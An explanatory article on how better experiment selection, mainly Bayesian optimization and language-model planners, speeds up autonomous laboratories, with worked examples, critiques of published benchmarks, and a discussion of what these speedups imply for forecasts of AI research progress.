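# How much better experiment selection can shorten discovery timelines: evidence from autonomous laboratories and estimates for AI research

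## Experiment selection, autonomous laboratories and research taste

Experiment selection means deciding what to try next in research, such as which compound to make or which AI training run to start. Since the 2000s, engineers have built laboratories in which software makes that choice and robots run the experiments. These laboratories have produced some of the few hard measurements of how much research gains from better choices. People who forecast the pace of AI research want the same number for their field, where it is much harder to measure.

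Two hypothetical teams with the same equipment are looking for catalysts. Each has a list of about 300 candidate metal combinations, 33 of which have the property they want, and can test ten a week. One team tests the candidates in random order and, on average, finds the last of the 33 at about the 292nd test, after 29 weeks. The other fits a statistical model to its results so far and always tests the candidate that the model rates most likely to succeed. It finds all 33 after about 100 tests, or ten weeks, which is just over a third of the time.

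The rate of ten tests a week is hypothetical, and the 292 follows from a simple probability calculation. The rest comes from *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues, 2022), which simulated both strategies on existing data about catalysts for converting carbon dioxide.

### Three sources of speed

A laboratory can finish a project sooner by choosing better experiments (selection), running more experiments per week (throughput), or learning more from each result (analysis). These are easy to confuse because all three shorten the project, so it helps to apply each one to the catalyst example.

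If the team that searches at random buys a robot that works through the night, its throughput doubles from ten candidates a week to 20. It still needs 292 tests, but it finishes in under 15 weeks.

To illustrate the effect of better analysis, suppose the measurements are noisy and the team has to test every candidate twice to trust the result. Its 292 candidates then require 584 tests, which take 58 weeks at the original ten a week. If a better way of reading the instrument makes one test enough, the project takes 29 weeks again, with the same candidates tested in the same order and at the same weekly rate.

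Better selection reduces the number of tests from 292 to 100. A team with both the robot and the statistical model can run those 100 tests at 20 a week and finish in five weeks. This is about six times as fast as before, but only a factor of three comes from better selection.

In practice, analysis and selection overlap, because the software picks the next test using a model of the earlier results. A laboratory that reads its results better therefore also chooses better. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) added noise to a simulated search and found that the same selection algorithm did worse as the noise grew. They warn that high throughput often can't make up for imprecise experiments.

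Kavalsky and colleagues, unusually, timed every step of one workflow, comparing a researcher working by hand with software. The experiments were quantum-mechanical calculations of how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface. The largest speedups came on the smallest tasks. Finding the places on the surface where a molecule can attach, for example, took ten minutes by hand and about a second by software. But all such manual work took less than an hour, while a single calculation ran for a day or more, so speeding up the manual work barely reduced the total time.

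Two other changes did move it. A calculation went from 72 hours to 20, partly because it started from a better first guess and partly because software restarted failed jobs at once, where a person might not notice until morning. That is a factor of 3.6. The selection algorithm then needed only a third of the candidates. Multiply 3.6 by 3 and the result is roughly the tenfold speedup that Kavalsky and colleagues report. (Replacing most of the calculations with a trained model, a further change, took the total to between 15 and 20.)

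The factor of 3 also has a weakness, as Kavalsky and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the algorithm with random search, whereas materials scientists draw on prior knowledge and on what their colleagues are working on. Kavalsky's team used random search partly because they knew of no model that could predict what human researchers would have tried.

Public claims about the speed of autonomous laboratories rarely come with a breakdown of how much is due to better experiment selection. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new inorganic materials, iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The article describes robots that run all night, an AI agent that proposes the next round of experiments, and a supercomputing centre that supports both, but people still set the direction of inquiry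 and decide what to test next. The figure doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from selection, but since people still make many of the choices, a good part of it presumably comes from running the robots overnight. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), from a University of Toronto programme with 50 such laboratories, credits a spinout company with finding new cooling fluids for data centres "roughly 100 times faster than conventional methods", also without a breakdown.

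Even throughput on its own can mislead. One of Volk and Abolhasani's own platforms could make 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but managed closer to 100 on the slower reactions they were studying. They recommend that laboratories report theoretical throughput, demonstrated throughput and search efficiency separately. Many laboratories don't measure search efficiency. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 111 studies of these laboratories and found that only 40% reported a direct effort to benchmark performance.

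Speed is also less useful if the results are unreliable. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the team's paper later needed a correction.

### How an autonomous laboratory works

An autonomous laboratory is one in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Many papers call it a self-driving lab. Ada, a laboratory for thin films, is a good example because its steps are so concrete. Its task was to improve a material used in some solar cells, by raising the ease with which positive charge moves through it. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions*, a review of the field, breaks Ada's work into eight steps:

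1. A robot mixes an ink containing the material.
2. It spins the ink into a thin film.
3. It heats the film.
4. It photographs the film.
5. It measures how the film absorbs light.
6. It measures how well the film conducts electricity.
7. Software combines the measurements into one score for how easily charge moves.
8. Software chooses the next recipe, using Bayesian optimization, a method that predicts the results of untried experiments and keeps track of how unsure each prediction is.

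Then the robot mixes the next ink. Engineers call this a closed loop because each result feeds into the next choice without a person deciding. A series of such experiments toward one goal is a campaign. Automation alone doesn't make a closed loop. Combinatorial chemistry, an older approach, can test huge numbers of compounds by machine, but *ChemOS*, a paper on software for running autonomous laboratories, points out that chemists design the whole campaign before it starts. Even if the first fifty results all suggested that more heat helps, a combinatorial campaign would go on testing the cold recipes.

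People still have to decide that charge movement is worth improving, which ingredients and temperatures the robot may vary, and how to turn the measurements into a score. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 and puts closed loops of this kind at level 3, where the system chooses and runs experiments but humans fix the question and the set of possible actions. People also handle repairs. Sisson writes that when a rack jams in the A-Lab at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, then tries to fix the problem from bed using the lab's cameras.

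The idea goes back to two "robot scientists" that Ross King and colleagues built. Adam studied which genes encode which enzymes in yeast. It chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them and used the results to update its hypotheses. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on Adam, reports that the researchers checked its conclusions with manual experiments. Eve, which King's group described in 2015, searched for drugs by screening compounds and using the results to choose which to screen next. Materials and chemistry laboratories adopted this approach in the late 2010s, and in 2025 Adesiji and colleagues described such laboratories as common.

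The newest systems add language models. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an updated Eve that combines language models with automated reasoning. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that researchers gave Eve the yeast genome, its metabolism and previous studies. Eve then selected biological questions, recommended experiments and judged the outcomes. King, the senior author, expects such laboratories to investigate biological systems much faster than is possible today, but he doesn't estimate how much faster. He still wants human scientists to set the research priorities. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Reshma Shetty, co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with its own autonomous laboratory, says the "really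 wild moment" was seeing a lab notebook entry written by the model.

Adam chose experiments to find out which explanation was true, while Eve chose them to find the best item in a large collection. Most later laboratories work on problems like Eve's, so most of the measured speedups come from such problems. This affects how well the measurements generalize to AI research. Much of that research also resembles Eve's problem, such as finding the best settings for a training run, but working out why a training method fails is closer to Adam's.

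### Research taste and a fixed supply of computing power

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue. A natural measure of it is progress per experiment. If one researcher needs 20 training runs to find an improvement that another finds in five, the second has four times the taste, at least on that kind of problem.

*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). An autonomous laboratory like Ada needs only tactical taste, because a person has already chosen the problem. Forecasters usually define research taste more broadly. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid AI progress, includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from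 them. This definition covers strategy and some of what the catalyst example called analysis, so a laboratory measurement captures only part of it.

Forecasters care so much about research taste mostly because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Suppose an AI company's computers can run 100 experiments a month, and AI systems start writing the code for each experiment 30 times as fast as people did. At first this helps a lot, because the computers no longer sit idle while someone finishes a program. But once they are busy around the clock, faster programming can't raise the total above 100 experiments a month. This limit is called the compute bottleneck. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, the bottleneck tightens over time because researchers find the easy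 ideas first and later ones take more experiments.

People inside AI companies expect computing power to limit their experiments. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers at these companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought concluded that even with 900 times the mental labour, a lack of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back.

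The company in the example could make its experiments smaller, catch bugs before they ruin a run, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, move to research that needs more thought and less computing, or choose better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, consider all of these and treat selection as the most important, because without better selection they expect limits on hardware and waiting time to cause sharply diminishing returns. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans through experiment selection alone.

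That figure is a judgment, and it is far from any speedup measured in a laboratory. The studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed had a median speedup of 6, mostly compared with random search. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a search through known recipes leaves no room for a brilliant new idea, and the algorithms in those studies were nowhere near the limits of intelligence. Still, anyone who uses a very large speedup in a forecast should be able to explain the part that exceeds what laboratories have measured.

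### The steps of an estimate

Getting from a laboratory measurement to a claim about AI research takes several steps, and an error in one carries through to the rest.

1. Find the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs. In the catalyst example it is about 3.
2. Change the reference. AI companies don't choose experiments at random, so the gain that counts is the gain over skilled people.
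3. Convert experiments into calendar time, since projects also spend weeks on things that better selection doesn't touch.
4. Decide how much of the gain survives in AI research, where nobody can write down the full list of candidate experiments in advance.
5. Check how well present AI systems judge research. A high ceiling on taste says little about when anyone will reach it.
6. Put the result into a model of AI progress with a fixed supply of computing power. Research on making AI safe needs its own estimate, because success there is often harder to score.

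Steps 2 and 3 can make the project's speedup much smaller than the selection gain. Suppose a project takes 30 weeks, with 18 spent running experiments one after another and 12 spent building equipment, waiting for deliveries and writing up. A selection gain of 3 cuts the 18 weeks to six but leaves the 12 unchanged, so the project takes 18 weeks and runs 1.7 times as fast. Now suppose the people choosing the experiments were already twice as good as random search. The algorithm's gain over them is then 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, so the experiments take 12 weeks and the whole project takes 24, a speedup of 1.25.

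## How an algorithm chooses the next experiment

The factor of 3 in these calculations came from using a statistical model to choose each test. The usual method is Bayesian optimization, and almost all the laboratories in the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected used it. It suits problems where each experiment is slow or expensive and nobody has a formula for the result. According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), it is typically used with at most a few hundred experiments and 20 or fewer adjustable settings.

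### The loop

A person first defines the search space, meaning the settings the laboratory may vary and their ranges. For a thin film, these settings might be the heating temperature and the share of each ingredient. Each combination of settings within these ranges is one possible experiment.

The algorithm needs a few results to start from. The simplest option is to pick the first experiments at random. Latin hypercube sampling spreads them more evenly by dividing the range of each setting into equal slices and placing the experiments so that every slice contains exactly one.

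Software then fits a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the real experiment that takes very little compute to evaluate. The standard choice is a Gaussian process. For every untried setting $x$, it gives a bell curve of possible results, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that measures the uncertainty. Both depend on a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the results at two settings are correlated, given the distance between them. As $x$ moves away from the tested settings, the prediction shifts from the measured results toward a default value, and the uncertainty grows from small to large.

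An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score for each untried setting. The laboratory runs an experiment at the setting with the highest score, adds the result to its data and refits the model. It repeats this cycle until the budget runs out.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement:

$$EI(x) = E[\max(0, f(x) - f^*)] = (\mu(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

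Here $f(x)$ is the unknown result at $x$, $f^*$ is the best result so far, and $E$ is the average over the model's bell curve. $\Phi(Z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $Z$, and $\varphi(Z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $Z$. A result worse than the current best counts as zero improvement because the laboratory can keep the current best.

The upper confidence bound is simpler:

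$$UCB(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

The user sets $\beta$, which controls how much uncertainty raises the score. With $\beta = 4$, the score is the predicted result plus two standard deviations.

### One round by hand

Suppose a laboratory varies only the temperature at which it heats a film, and wants the highest conductivity, in arbitrary units. Before any tests, the model expects 50 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 15. The first test, at 150 °C, gives 65, and measurement error is negligible. With a single result, the Gaussian process formulas reduce to

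$$\mu(x) = 50 + \rho\,(65 - 50), \qquad \sigma(x) = 15\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the result at $x$ and the result at 150 °C. In this example the kernel is $\rho = \exp(-(d/50)^2)$, with $d$ the distance in degrees. Three candidates for the second test then score as follows, with $\rho$ rounded.

| Candidate | $\rho$ | Predicted result | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound ($\beta = 4$) |
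|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 °C | 0.96 | 64.4 | 4.2 | 1.39 | 72.8 |
| 185 °C | 0.6 | 59 | 12 | 2.37 | 83 |
| 300 °C | 0 | 50 | 15 | 1.25 | 80 |

For 185 °C, $Z$ is (59 − 65)/12, or −0.5. That makes $\Phi(Z)$ 0.309 and $\varphi(Z)$ 0.352, so expected improvement is −6 × 0.309 + 12 × 0.352, or 2.37.

Both rules choose 185 °C, although its predicted result is worse than that of 160 °C and worse than the 65 already measured. The film at 160 °C has a 44% chance of beating 65, but if it did, the average margin would be only about 3 points. At 185 °C, the chance is 31% and the average margin is nearly 8 points. The upper confidence bound's choice also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, it ignores uncertainty and picks 160 °C, and with $\beta = 16$, it picks 300 °C, where the model has no information.

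Suppose the test at 185 °C gives 71. The refitted model then predicts about 68 at 160 °C, with an uncertainty of about 2. The expected improvement at 160 °C drops below 0.1, which nearly rules out that temperature without a test.

Expected improvement is the best possible rule only if one experiment remains, because it does not account for how a result could improve later choices. This may make little difference in practice. Frazier reports that in the few problems where researchers could compute the best long-range plan, rules based only on the next experiment's result did almost as well.

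### Where the savings come from and where they fail

The algorithm needs fewer tests than random search only because results at different settings are correlated. The second test above changed the prediction for every nearby temperature, whereas random search treats each result as information about a single setting.

If conductivity changed sharply every few degrees, that advantage would disappear. Replacing 50 with 5 in the kernel lowers the correlation between the conductivities at 150 and 160 °C from 0.96 to 0.02, so the first test barely helps predict the result at 160 °C. An isolated peak, such as one excellent catalyst whose close relatives are all poor, is also hard to find because nearby results give no sign of it. The algorithm may use up its experiments on a broad region of merely good results.

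A noisy result changes the model's predictions less. If the measurement error in the example also had a standard deviation of 15, the first test would raise the prediction at 185 °C to only 54.5, compared with 59 for a noise-free measurement. Noise also makes expected improvement harder to apply, because the best reading so far may be high only by chance. Frazier notes that another acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, can do substantially better with noisy measurements. It scores an experiment by how much the result is expected to raise the highest predicted value anywhere in the space.

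The algorithm also depends on people, or on other software, to define the search space and record the results sensibly. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization. One of its campaigns shows how a small coding decision can misdirect a search. The goal was a mixture of ethanol and a surfactant whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The optimizer suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol, more than the equipment could make. The agent's program recorded this as an angle of 180 degrees, far from the target, and the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Later, a shifted backlight spoiled the measurements of two mixtures close to the best found so far, and the program recorded those as 180 degrees too.

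The agent eventually found the mistake and restarted from the 18 valid results. The best angle it reached was 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the two ingredients probably couldn't produce 65 degrees, in which case no choice of acquisition function would have helped.

### Testing explanations

Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting. The robot scientist Adam instead aimed to decide between hypotheses. For that purpose, an experiment with a poor result can be just as useful as one with a good result, provided the hypotheses predict different outcomes.

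The standard score for such experiments is expected information gain, the average amount by which a result will reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses:

$$EIG(x) = H[p(h)] - E_y\big[H[p(h \mid y, x)]\big]$$

Here $p(h)$ is the current probability of each hypothesis $h$, and $p(h \mid y, x)$ is its probability after experiment $x$ has given result $y$. $E_y$ is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability under current beliefs. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to $-\sum p \log_2 p$. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain.

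Suppose yeast needs an enzyme to grow, and either gene 1 or gene 2 encodes it, with equal probability. Deleting gene 1 stops growth 90% of the time if gene 1 is the right one, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Either outcome shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Deleting both genes would give a clear result, but growth stops under either hypothesis, so the expected information gain is zero.

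The two aims overlap in entropy search, which Frazier also describes and which applies the same formula to hypotheses about which setting is best. But a campaign can find the best setting without explaining why it is best. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that such a campaign supports the claim that the laboratory reached its target under the stated conditions, but doesn't by itself support a claim about the general mechanism.

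Expected information gain is limited because it only counts hypotheses somebody has written down. Even if neither gene encodes the enzyme, the calculation above still gives an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

### Batches and cheap tests

In the description so far, the laboratory runs one experiment at a time. Many machines can run dozens at once, and waiting for each result before starting the next experiment lengthens the project. Taking the ten highest-scoring experiments makes a poor batch, because they tend to be similar and would provide much the same information.

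One solution is to score the whole batch by how much its best experiment is expected to improve on the best result so far. An approximation called "constant liar" takes less computation. The software picks the first experiment, pretends that the result was some fixed value, usually the predicted one, and updates the model before picking the second. In the temperature example, pretending to know the result at 185 °C removes most of the uncertainty near that temperature, so the software picks a temperature farther away next. A batch is still somewhat less efficient than running the experiments one at a time, because the last experiment can't draw on the real result of the first.

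An algorithm can also save resources by running approximate experiments before full ones, a method statisticians call multi-fidelity optimization. The approximate version might be a coarse simulation or, in machine learning, a training run with less data or fewer steps. Suppose an approximate test uses a tenth of the resources of a full experiment. Screening 100 candidates with the approximate test and then running the full experiment on the best ten uses the resources of 20 full experiments, instead of the 100 needed to fully test every candidate.

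A quick test can stand in for a slower one only if it ranks candidates in roughly the right order. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes using a quick hardness test to predict the tensile strength of a printed metal part, which takes longer to measure. Within one family of alloys, the two usually rise together, but a part with hidden pores can pass the hardness test and still snap under tension. The proposed system would therefore run the tensile test whenever its prediction was too uncertain. Hur and Lee haven't yet measured how much this saves.

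Plain expected improvement can't make this trade-off, because a cheap test never sets a new record on the real measure and so always scores zero. The knowledge gradient and entropy search can make it because their scores include what a test reveals about other experiments.

### Prior knowledge and language-model planners

A chemist starting a campaign already knows a good deal about which reactions tend to work. Bayesian optimization can use some of this knowledge, for example by searching a narrower space of experiments or using a model that predicts similar results for similar molecules, but neither is guaranteed to help. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) found that describing molecules by their chemical properties improved the search on one reaction dataset and made it worse on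 two others.

Language models offer a more flexible way to use existing chemical knowledge, because they are trained on much of the chemical literature. They can, for example, choose the first experiments in a campaign. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) compared first experiments based on a language model's knowledge with ones chosen by Latin hypercube sampling in one materials campaign. The experiments based on the model's knowledge did better, with the largest gains in the earliest stages.

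A language model can also replace the algorithm and choose every experiment. MacKnight's team tested this on six datasets of chemical reactions whose results were already known. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on the five datasets with a single goal, but did worse on the sixth, which had two competing goals. The team also recommends Bayesian optimization for continuous variables such as temperature and for unfamiliar chemistry.

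Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave language-model planners shuffled results, pairing each past experiment with another experiment's outcome. The planners did about as well as they did with the true results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which genes to switch off, it found 59 useful genes on one dataset with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. It seemed to rely on what it already knew and to learn little from the experiments.

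The most careful comparison, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared five newer language models with statistical optimizers on seven datasets. The language models outperformed the optimizers on two datasets, but no setup decisively beat the statistical methods overall. To measure the value of prior knowledge, the researchers hid the chemistry behind meaningless labels. Knowing the chemistry was worth about one batch of experiments in a ten-batch campaign (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6), so the true value could be zero.

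Akke and colleagues also found that the models went wrong by repeatedly choosing experiments close to ones already in the prompt, even though 92% of their reasoning records mentioned exploring. This may also explain Gupta's result, since shuffling the outcomes leaves the same experiments in the prompt, and the model can still choose ones close to them.

The choice of comparison method probably explains part of the disagreement with MacKnight and colleagues. Akke and colleagues used optimizers that performed well on each particular dataset, while MacKnight and colleagues used a general-purpose package. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that strong purpose-built methods are the right comparison.

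All three tests took their results from existing data. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a robot that mixed food dyes to match a target colour. The planner was Claude Opus 5, which could write and run its own code. It matched the first target in 10 experiments, compared with 21 for Bayesian optimization, and the second in 23, compared with 34. It matched the third in 11, while Bayesian optimization failed to match it within its limit of 48 experiments. These are acceleration factors of 2.1, 1.5 and more than 4.

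The result is striking, partly because the planner had no information that the task involved colour. It fitted curves that level off as more dye is added, which suited the data. But Qin and colleagues ran only one campaign per target and method, so luck could explain much of the difference. The Bayesian optimizer also had to start with 12 random mixtures, while the planner started with five that it chose. This accounts for seven of the 11 experiments saved on each of the first two targets.

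A model's general ability in chemistry is a poor guide to how well it will choose the next experiment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 language models on a range of chemistry research tasks, and the model that ranked twelfth overall was the best at closed-loop optimization.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Gupta and colleagues tested a hybrid in which the language model proposes a few promising candidates and a simple rule fills the batch with their nearest neighbours. This hybrid matched or beat the classical methods. Möller and colleagues use Bayesian optimization to choose most experiments, while the language model sets up the search, monitors for faults and adjusts the campaign when something goes wrong or the operator changes the goal. In a five-day chemistry campaign, their system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The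 language model chose the first six, and the Bayesian optimizer chose the other 17.

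## Measured speedups over random and grid search

A campaign that raises a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments doesn't by itself show how much the choice of experiments contributed. Random selection might also have reached 59%, perhaps after 40 experiments or after 400. To find out, researchers run or simulate a second campaign on the same problem with a simpler way of choosing experiments, called the reference strategy, and compare the two.

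### Acceleration factor and enhancement factor

The acceleration factor measures how much sooner the tested method reaches a target:

$$AF(y) = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}(y)}{n_{\text{test}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the target, and $n_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $n_{\text{test}}(y)$ are the numbers of experiments each campaign needs before its best result reaches $y$. The enhancement factor instead fixes the number of experiments, $n$, and compares the best results so far:

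$$EF(n) = \frac{y_{\text{test}}(n)}{y_{\text{ref}}(n)}$$

Random search is the most common reference, and its typical performance follows from simple probability. Suppose the target is any setting in the top 1% of the search space. A random experiment misses it 99% of the time, so the chance that $n$ random experiments all miss is $0.99^n$. This falls to one half when

$$0.99^n = 0.5, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

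Random search therefore needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of success. If a guided method has an even chance after 12, its acceleration factor is 69/12, or about 5.7.

That factor depends heavily on the target. In the table below, the random search numbers come from the same formula, and the guided method's numbers are hypothetical.

| Target | Random search | Guided method | Acceleration factor |
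|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 69 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 693 | 20 | 35 |

Random search takes about ten times as long to find a target that is ten times as rare. The guided method needs only a few more experiments, because by then its model has already located the right region. All three rows describe the same method on the same problem, so a team that picked its target after seeing the results could report a speedup of 1.2 or 35. An easy target also limits the possible speedup, since no method can be more than seven times as fast as a random search that needs only seven experiments.

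The same performance can look very different when measured by the enhancement factor. Suppose the possible results range evenly from 0 to 100, so the top 1% are those of 99 or more. After 12 random experiments, the median best result is $100 \times 0.5^{1/12}$, or about 94. The guided method has reached 99 by then, so its enhancement factor is 1.05, meaning its result is 5% better, even though it is 5.7 times as fast as random search.

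The enhancement factor also depends on the units. If guided search finds a material that melts at 100 °C and random search finds one that melts at 50 °C, the factor is 2. In kelvins, the same two materials give 373/323, or 1.15. The acceleration factor avoids this problem because the number of experiments needed to reach a given melting point doesn't depend on the units. Acceleration factors for the same target also multiply. If one algorithm is five times as fast as random search and a second is twice as fast as the first, the second is ten times as fast as random search.

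### The published benchmarks

Adesiji and colleagues found 63 benchmarks in 42 studies of autonomous laboratories. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be larger when the experiments had more adjustable settings.

Enhancement factors peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension and then declined. For a search over four settings, the peak would come between 40 and 80 experiments. After that, the guided campaign has little left to gain, while random search keeps improving. The height of the peak varied far more than its position, largely because researchers use "enhancement factor" for two different ratios. Studies that compared the best property value had peaks between 1 and 2. The largest factor was 23 in studies that compared the number of good candidates found.

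Adesiji and colleagues conclude that autonomous laboratories reach top results on average six times faster than random sampling. But their table of acceleration factors has 33 entries, and only 19 of them use random search as the reference. Sorting the entries by reference, and then by where the results came from, gives these figures:

| Entries | Number | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
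| All | 33 | 1.3 | 6 | 100 |
| Reference: random search | 19 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Reference: grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 2.5 | 35 | 61 |
| Reference: another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 20 |
| Comparison with people | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Source: new physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 56 |
| Source: existing experimental data | 19 | 1.3 | 5 | 100 |
| Source: computer models | 7 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 25 |

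The median acceleration factor against grids and Latin hypercubes is seven times the median against random search, but grids aren't necessarily seven times worse at finding good settings, because the two comparisons often count experiments differently. A comparison with random search normally counts experiments up to the target, whereas a comparison with a grid often counts the whole grid, including experiments after the best point. Researchers also choose how fine the grid is. Doubling the number of values for each of four settings makes a grid 16 times as large, and the acceleration factor grows with it even if none of the extra points is better.

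Differences in the baseline also explain much of the high median for physical experiments. Four of the seven entries in that group compare the algorithm with a grid or a Latin hypercube, and only two compare it with random search.

Two of the seven entries are doubtful. One is a factor of 37.5 for Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). Smart Dope ran 150 experiments chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and then four experiments chosen by an algorithm beat the best of them. The factor appears to be 150 divided by 4. But the algorithm learned from those 150 experiments, so it used 154 in total, and nobody ran a separate reference campaign. The other doubtful entry is a factor of 20 for a catalyst search. The table labels it experimental, but according to the review's text, the study used an existing dataset. Without these two entries, the median for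 physical experiments drops from 18 to 10.

That leaves one physical comparison with random search, a campaign to make gold nanoparticles with particular optical properties. The table lists its speedup as a factor of 10. Random search did not meet the last of the campaign's four goals within 30 rounds, so the true ratio for that goal is unknown.

The median of 5 against random search is more reliable, but it is based on only 19 entries. A 94% confidence interval for the median would run from 4 to 10 if the entries were independent, but they aren't, because several papers supply two or three each. Taking the middle value from each paper leaves 13 values with a median of 7.4. These data can't narrow the typical speedup much further than a factor of 4 to 10.

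The link between speedup and the number of settings also weakens when only comparisons with random search are counted. The median speedup is 5 for the 11 entries with three or four settings and about 6 for the eight with five or more.

Selective reporting probably inflates all of these figures. Most of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined had no benchmark, and a team whose algorithm did worse than random search has little reason to publish the comparison. None of the 33 factors is below 1, although tests on catalysts have shown that guided search can be slower than random search.

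### Catalysts, printed structures and thin films

*Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) used existing measurements to simulate searches for catalysts for the oxygen-producing half of water splitting. For each of four sets of six metals, the data covered all 2,121 compositions that contain up to four of the metals, in steps of 10%. In each simulated search, an algorithm started from two random catalysts, chose a third, looked up its measured activity, updated its model and then chose the next. The study ran each version of the algorithm 50 times from different starting points.

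A catalyst counted as good if it was in the top 1%, or 21 of the 2,121. As in the calculation above, random search needs about 69 tests for an even chance of finding one. On the first set that Rohr and colleagues studied, the best of three statistical models was three times as fast as random search, and the other two were less than twice as fast. For a 90% chance, the models were between 2 and 5 times as fast. There isn't much room to do better, because the models needed 10 to 100 tests before their predictions were reliable, and by then random search has a fair chance of having found a good catalyst.

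The speedup was larger when the goal was to find most of the good catalysts. Two of the models typically found 80% of them in about 100 tests. Random search has to test about 80% of the list, or roughly 1,700 catalysts, so the speedup is about 17-fold. Rohr and colleagues put the maximum speedup for their data at around 20-fold.

They also tried to build a model that predicts the activity of every catalyst, a goal closer to understanding, and guided search hardly helped. Any rule that favoured promising catalysts did worse than random search, however many experiments were run, because it collected too little data on the bad ones. A rule that always tested the catalyst with the most uncertain predicted activity did slightly better than random search, but only after 300 to 1,000 tests, depending on the set. Across all goals and settings, the worst combinations took more than 20 times as many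 experiments as random search. Adesiji and colleagues list this study with speedup factors of 10 and 5.

Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, made their comparison with real objects. Their laboratory had five 3D printers, a robot arm and a machine that crushed the printed parts. Each part was a "crossed barrel", two platforms joined by twisted hollow columns. The algorithm could vary the number, twist, radius and thickness of the columns to maximize toughness, the energy a part absorbs before it fails. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each printed and crushed three times, for a total of 1,800 tests.

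The team then ran six guided campaigns of 100 tests each and, as a check, printed ten copies of the design that each campaign predicted to be best. Five of the six designs were tougher than the best one predicted from the grid, which had taken 1,800 tests, 18 times as many as each campaign. In a further campaign with several printers working at once, the predicted design matched the grid's after 32 tests, so the grid had taken about 56 times as many.

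Both numbers come from the same study and the same grid. The 18 uses a budget that the team fixed in advance, and the campaigns may have passed the grid well before it ran out. The 56 uses the point at which one campaign drew level, so it depends on a single run. Both also count every design in the grid three times. With one test per design, the factors would be 6 and 19, although the grid's data would have been noisier. (When the team printed one design 240 times, the standard deviation of its toughness was 13% of the average.)

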